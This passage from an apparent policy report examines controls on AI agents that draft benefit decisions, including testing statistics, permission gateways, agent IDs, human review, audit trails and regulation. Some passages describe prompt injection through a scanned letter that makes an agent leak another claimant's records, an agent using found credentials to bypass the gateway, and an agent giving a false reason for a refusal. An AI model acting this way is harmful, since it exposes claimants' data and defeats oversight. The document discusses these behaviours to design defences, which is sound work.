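| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 200 | 600 |
| Ineligible people paid | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total errors | 1,200 | 900 |

The strict setting is more accurate overall, but it refuses three times as many eligible people. Testing can't determine which setting is better, because that is a political choice. If an engineer picks the strict setting for its higher accuracy score, the office makes that choice without realizing it.

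Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls government "scrutable" when outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. He proposes requiring an agency that relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases to keep a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would describe what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, which weaknesses testers found, and why the agency deployed it despite them. It would also name the officials in charge and record whether reviewers actually use their discretion. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts mail.

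An agency could write a dossier merely to justify a decision it had already made. To address this, Caputo proposes making the dossier part of the official record, so that a claimant could use its gaps in court.

### What 300 flawless tests show

Before launch, the office tests the agent on old claims. Schmitz and colleagues, who interviewed the six German officials, recommend testing the whole task instead of its separate parts, and comparing the results with the existing human process. They want caseworkers to help design the tests. Experienced officials should decide each test claim afresh, because the old decision may have been wrong.

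Suppose the agent gets all 300 test claims right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

An agent with a 1% error rate would make about 1,000 errors in 100,000 claims, but it would still pass a 300-case test without an error about one time in 20. The office's agent may be much better than that, but a test of this size cannot show it. After a flawless test, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To lower that bound to 0.1%, or 100 errors a year, the office would need about 3,000 flawless cases. A single error in the 300-case test would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

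The calculation assumes that the 300 claims are representative of future ones. Even if they are, a low overall error rate can hide serious problems for a small group. If 2% of claimants have a rare illness, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If all six decisions are correct, the upper bound on the group's error rate is still 39%, or almost 800 of its 2,000 members. The office should therefore test extra claims from groups it has reason to worry about.

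The cases must also be independent. If all 300 claims came through ten charities that each use a standard letter, the test may provide little more information than a test of ten claims, for which the bound is 26%.

Claimants will also adapt to the agent, so even a random sample of old claims may not represent future ones. Suppose the agent wrongly treats one stock sentence about cooking as proof that a person needs help. If one old claim in 1,000 contains the sentence, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 test claims does. After launch, a website recommends the sentence and 5% of claimants copy it. If half of them do not qualify, the agent will draft 2,500 wrong approvals a year, well above the maximum of 1,000 errors that the test seemed to establish. These claimants need not be dishonest, since many may trust the website's advice.

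A random sample of old claims is also unlikely to contain deliberate attacks. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, recommends in the Mail & Guardian that testers plant conflicting instructions and invitations to override approvals, then check whether the agent refuses, logs the attempt and alerts someone. These tests can find weaknesses, but they don't provide an error rate, because attackers do not choose their methods at random.

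### Permissions enforced outside the agent

Tsipursky proposes a written "authority budget" for every public-service agent. It would list which records the agent may read, which changes it may propose, who may receive information, and which decisions need an official's approval. The benefits agent could read the claim it is working on, ask for a missing document and save a draft, but it could not close a file, change bank details or open other people's records.

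A separate program, called a gateway, has to enforce the list by blocking every action not on it. Telling the agent to follow the list is not enough, as Mona's second impersonation showed.

The gateway can also limit quantities, as the market access rule requires of brokers. The office expects 400 claims a day, so it might cap the agent at 500 drafts and 800 letters a day. If a faulty update makes the agent ask every claimant for the same unnecessary form, the cap stops it after 800 letters. A payment system could hold all payments once the day's total exceeds a set amount. Such limits do not catch slow errors. Several agents can also do serious damage together while each stays within its own limit, so the office needs a combined cap as well.

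Attackers can misuse an agent's legitimate access. An attacker might hide instructions in a scanned letter for the agent to copy another claimant's medical report into its reply. If the agent complied, it would be using its own authority on the attacker's behalf, which security specialists call a "confused deputy" attack. If the gateway opens only one claim at a time, the agent cannot reach the other report.

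Narrow permissions are difficult to write because an agent's needs may change as it gathers information. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes this problem. Staff who get tired of blocked requests may give the agent more access. An agent may also find passwords or access keys left in a file and use them to bypass the gateway. Even perfect permissions do not stop an agent from doing permitted tasks badly. For example, an agent allowed to request documents could ask for a letter the claimant has already sent.

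### Identifying the agent

The gateway also needs to identify which agent is making each request, which it cannot do if agents share a login. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in October 2026, sets out ten principles for identifying agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

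In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if one has read a malicious document. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as test results, past incidents and the instance's "ancestors". If the benefits agent starts three helper agents and one of them sends a wrong letter, the ID would link that letter to the original agent.

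An ID is useful only if others can verify it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures help against these attacks, but they do not show that the information in the ID is accurate. People can also lend their IDs to others, and a record of everything an agent has done can reveal a lot about its user. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without an ID but should still admit them.

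An ID could also carry a certificate stating, for example, that an auditor has tested the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that a certificate may be worthless, citing TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not perform the checks it claimed to. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

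An institution may sometimes be able to trace an agent that shows no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a distinctive piece of text (a "canary") where the agent will encounter it, then having the AI company search its records for the session that contains it. In tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Canaries based on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and agents that filtered them out did their tasks less well. The method could help an institution that has no relationship with the agent's operator, as in the Australian portal case, but it depends on the AI company's cooperation, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can avoid the search.

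### Review by people who can disagree

An official must approve every draft, but this protects claimants only if the official examines each one. NIST warned in August 2026 that people who receive constant requests for approval start granting them by reflex, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. One alternative NIST described is to approve a "flight plan" in advance and stop the agent only when it departs from it. This would suit routine letters to claimants but not refusals, because an agent can follow the plan exactly and still misread the evidence.

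An office could concentrate its officials' time on the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. An official might spend 15 minutes checking a draft approval. Whenever the agent proposes a refusal, the official would decide the case from the original documents before seeing the agent's draft. Managers should not count a disagreement with the agent against the official's productivity.

Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve drafts faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrule the system. For high-stakes decisions, he would require officials to write down their own reasons. Speed and override rates are useful warning signs, but they do not measure the quality of review, as the unjustified overrides at the Department of Veterans Affairs showed.

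A better measure would be to plant drafts with known errors, making sure that none of them reaches a claimant. If officials catch 60 of 100 planted errors, and the agent makes mistakes in 2% of its drafts, about 800 wrong decisions a year will get past them:

- 100,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 800

Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true number could be higher.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision has to move from separate compliance units to the departments that use the agent, because agents produce too many events for a distant unit to follow. But the officials they interviewed reported heavy workloads and little digital expertise, and many staff already regarded supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. The researchers recommend designing the controls with caseworkers, in the caseworkers' own language, and leaving technical monitoring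 to specialists. For example, a caseworker could see "this letter was not used" instead of a confidence score. The researchers would also keep some central oversight, because an agent may influence the people who work with it every day.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. Interviewees who had worked in teams that combined project staff and compliance experts reported more successful projects, but none of the six agencies tested the arrangement on an agent.

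Another AI system could check every draft. Chan and colleagues point out that capable monitors cost money to run and that cheaper ones may miss more. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, it may misread a letter in the same way the agent did.

### Records and samples of finished claims

The audit trail should show which documents the agent opened, what it tried to do, what the gateway blocked, which version of the model it used and who approved the result. The gateway has to write this record, not the agent. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

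Even a complete audit trail does not reveal why the agent reached a conclusion. The agent may cite a missing letter as the reason for refusing a claim when the refusal was due to something else. An auditor can test this by adding the letter to a copy of the claim and running the agent again. The trail will also have gaps wherever work is done on paper or in an old system, and it is of little use if nobody looks at it.

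The office should therefore draw a random sample of finished claims every month, including those that nobody appealed, and have officials decide them afresh. Suppose the office samples 250 claims a month and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. If 0.2% of its decisions are normally wrong, it will start a needless investigation in about one month in 70. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, the office has an 88% chance of noticing in the first month. By then about 170 people will have received wrong decisions, so the office also needs daily caps.

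The reviewers must also check whether the letters meet the legal requirements, which the Department of Veterans Affairs left off its checklist.

A new version of the model makes the original test results unreliable. Caputo would require an agency to give public notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the treatment of particular groups. The office could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 claims. It would need to compare the decisions claim by claim, because the totals can match even when individual decisions change. Both versions may refuse 300 claims, for example, even though 50 people have moved from approval to refusal and another 50 from refusal to approval. The office should also decide beforehand how much change is material, because managers who have already paid for an update will be tempted to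 call its effects minor.

### Appeal, suspension and repair

A refused claimant needs to know which evidence the office considered and how to challenge the decision. Tsipursky argues that people without a smartphone or reliable internet should be able to ask for human review in person. A language model could explain refusals in plain words, but Caputo notes that an agency could also use the explanation to discourage appeals. The office should compare successful appeals. If three claimants win because a letter was discarded, it should search for other claimants with the same problem.

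Suppose this search finds that the agent treats any second letter from the same doctor as a duplicate. Staff should be able to withdraw the agent's access at once, without its cooperation. They also need to be able to work without it. If the office has cut its officials from 63 to 32, those who remain can decide only about half of the 400 claims that arrive each day. The backlog would grow by about 200 claims a day, and managers would be under pressure to switch the agent back on.

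The office can use the audit trail to find every claim with a discarded letter and reopen it without waiting for an appeal. It can restore saved versions of its files, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed a wrongful refusal, so it may owe compensation as well as arrears. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals can make developers and users less careful, because someone else has to undo the mistakes.

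If a court finds the fault first, cancelling every decision the agent prepared could leave thousands of unaffected people without a valid award. Caputo therefore prefers targeted orders in most cases, but thinks cancellation may be necessary if a system has systematically refused eligible people.

The fault should also go into an incident report, because other offices may be using the same agent. People outside the office can notice problems its staff miss, as when a doctor's surgery receives 40 identical requests for letters it has already sent. Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation as a way to make organisations less afraid of admitting mistakes. But AI can produce many convincing false reports, and a true report achieves little unless someone has a duty to respond. Reports also need to be prompt, as OpenAI's late notice to Australia showed.

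### What is binding in late 2026

Much of the guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. The main binding rules apply to AI systems in general:

| | Is it binding? | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, once they apply | Risk management, logs, human oversight, incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | Issued in April 2025 |
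| NIST's work on agents | No | Identity, permissions, audit trails | Principles published, practice guide to follow |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No | Limits on agents, human accountability, technical controls, user training | Published in January 2026 |

The EU AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment, but not those that profile people. An agent that weighs a person's health to draft a benefit decision probably profiles that person, so it is unlikely to be exempt. An office using such an agent would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Meanwhile,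 EU data protection law still restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The US memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President. It requires agencies to stop using a "high-impact" system that does not meet its minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Caputo notes that agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. He wants to put similar duties into statute so that courts can enforce them. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run food stamps and unemployment insurance.

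Caputo also proposes that if an agency passes an independent audit against set standards, courts should presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable unless a challenger identifies a specific flaw. This would encourage agencies to pay for audits, but if the audit was weak, the presumption could make a bad system harder to challenge.

NIST launched a wider programme in February 2026 to support industry-led standards for agents. Its stated aims include public trust and American dominance in the technology (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The law firm Pillsbury points out that such work is not binding but often influences regulators and government purchasing. The benefits office could make the ten principles binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

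Singapore's framework asks organisations to assess risks, limit agents' powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls and train users (Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

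### Do the controls work, and do they cancel the savings?

There is little direct evidence that these measures work for agents in public offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether agent identities, permission systems and activity logs would be effective or practical at scale. No agency appears to have published a comparison of an agent with and without such controls, or a full account of what the controls cost.

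The evidence for sampling is the most convincing, although it comes from older software. In the audit of claims by veterans' survivors, a small sample was enough to expose widespread faults. Knight Capital's losses are a strong argument for automatic limits. Human review has a mixed record, and its success depends heavily on what the reviewers can see.

Critics can reasonably object that all this checking will use up the time the agent saves. With invented but plausible figures, the benefits office would need:

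- 17,500 hours to check 70,000 draft approvals for 15 minutes each
- 30,000 hours to decide 30,000 proposed refusals in full
- 3,000 hours to decide 3,000 sampled claims afresh
- 8,000 hours for five specialists to run tests, permissions, logs and incident response

The total is 58,500 hours, compared with 100,000 without the agent, so the office saves 41,500 hours before paying for the software. If officials only glanced at each draft for three minutes, the apparent saving would be 95,000 hours. The controls cut that saving by more than half. But most of the apparent saving would come from not reading the claims, and the office could save that time without AI by approving claims unread.

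A related objection to Caputo's proposal is that his dossiers and audits would add more procedure to a government already slowed by it. He replies that agencies can reuse an audit across many decisions, so oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers. He accepts that his proposal fails if this is wrong. He is partly right about the benefits office. A random sample of 3,000 claims gives about the same precision for a million claims as for 100,000, but the time officials spend on refusals grows with the number of refusals.

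The agent is therefore worthwhile only if the office receives enough claims. The sample and the specialists take 11,000 hours a year however many claims this office receives, while the agent saves about half an hour per claim. Below roughly 21,000 claims a year, the office would spend more time controlling the agent than the agent saved. A smaller office would have to share the tests and specialists with other offices or keep deciding its claims by hand.
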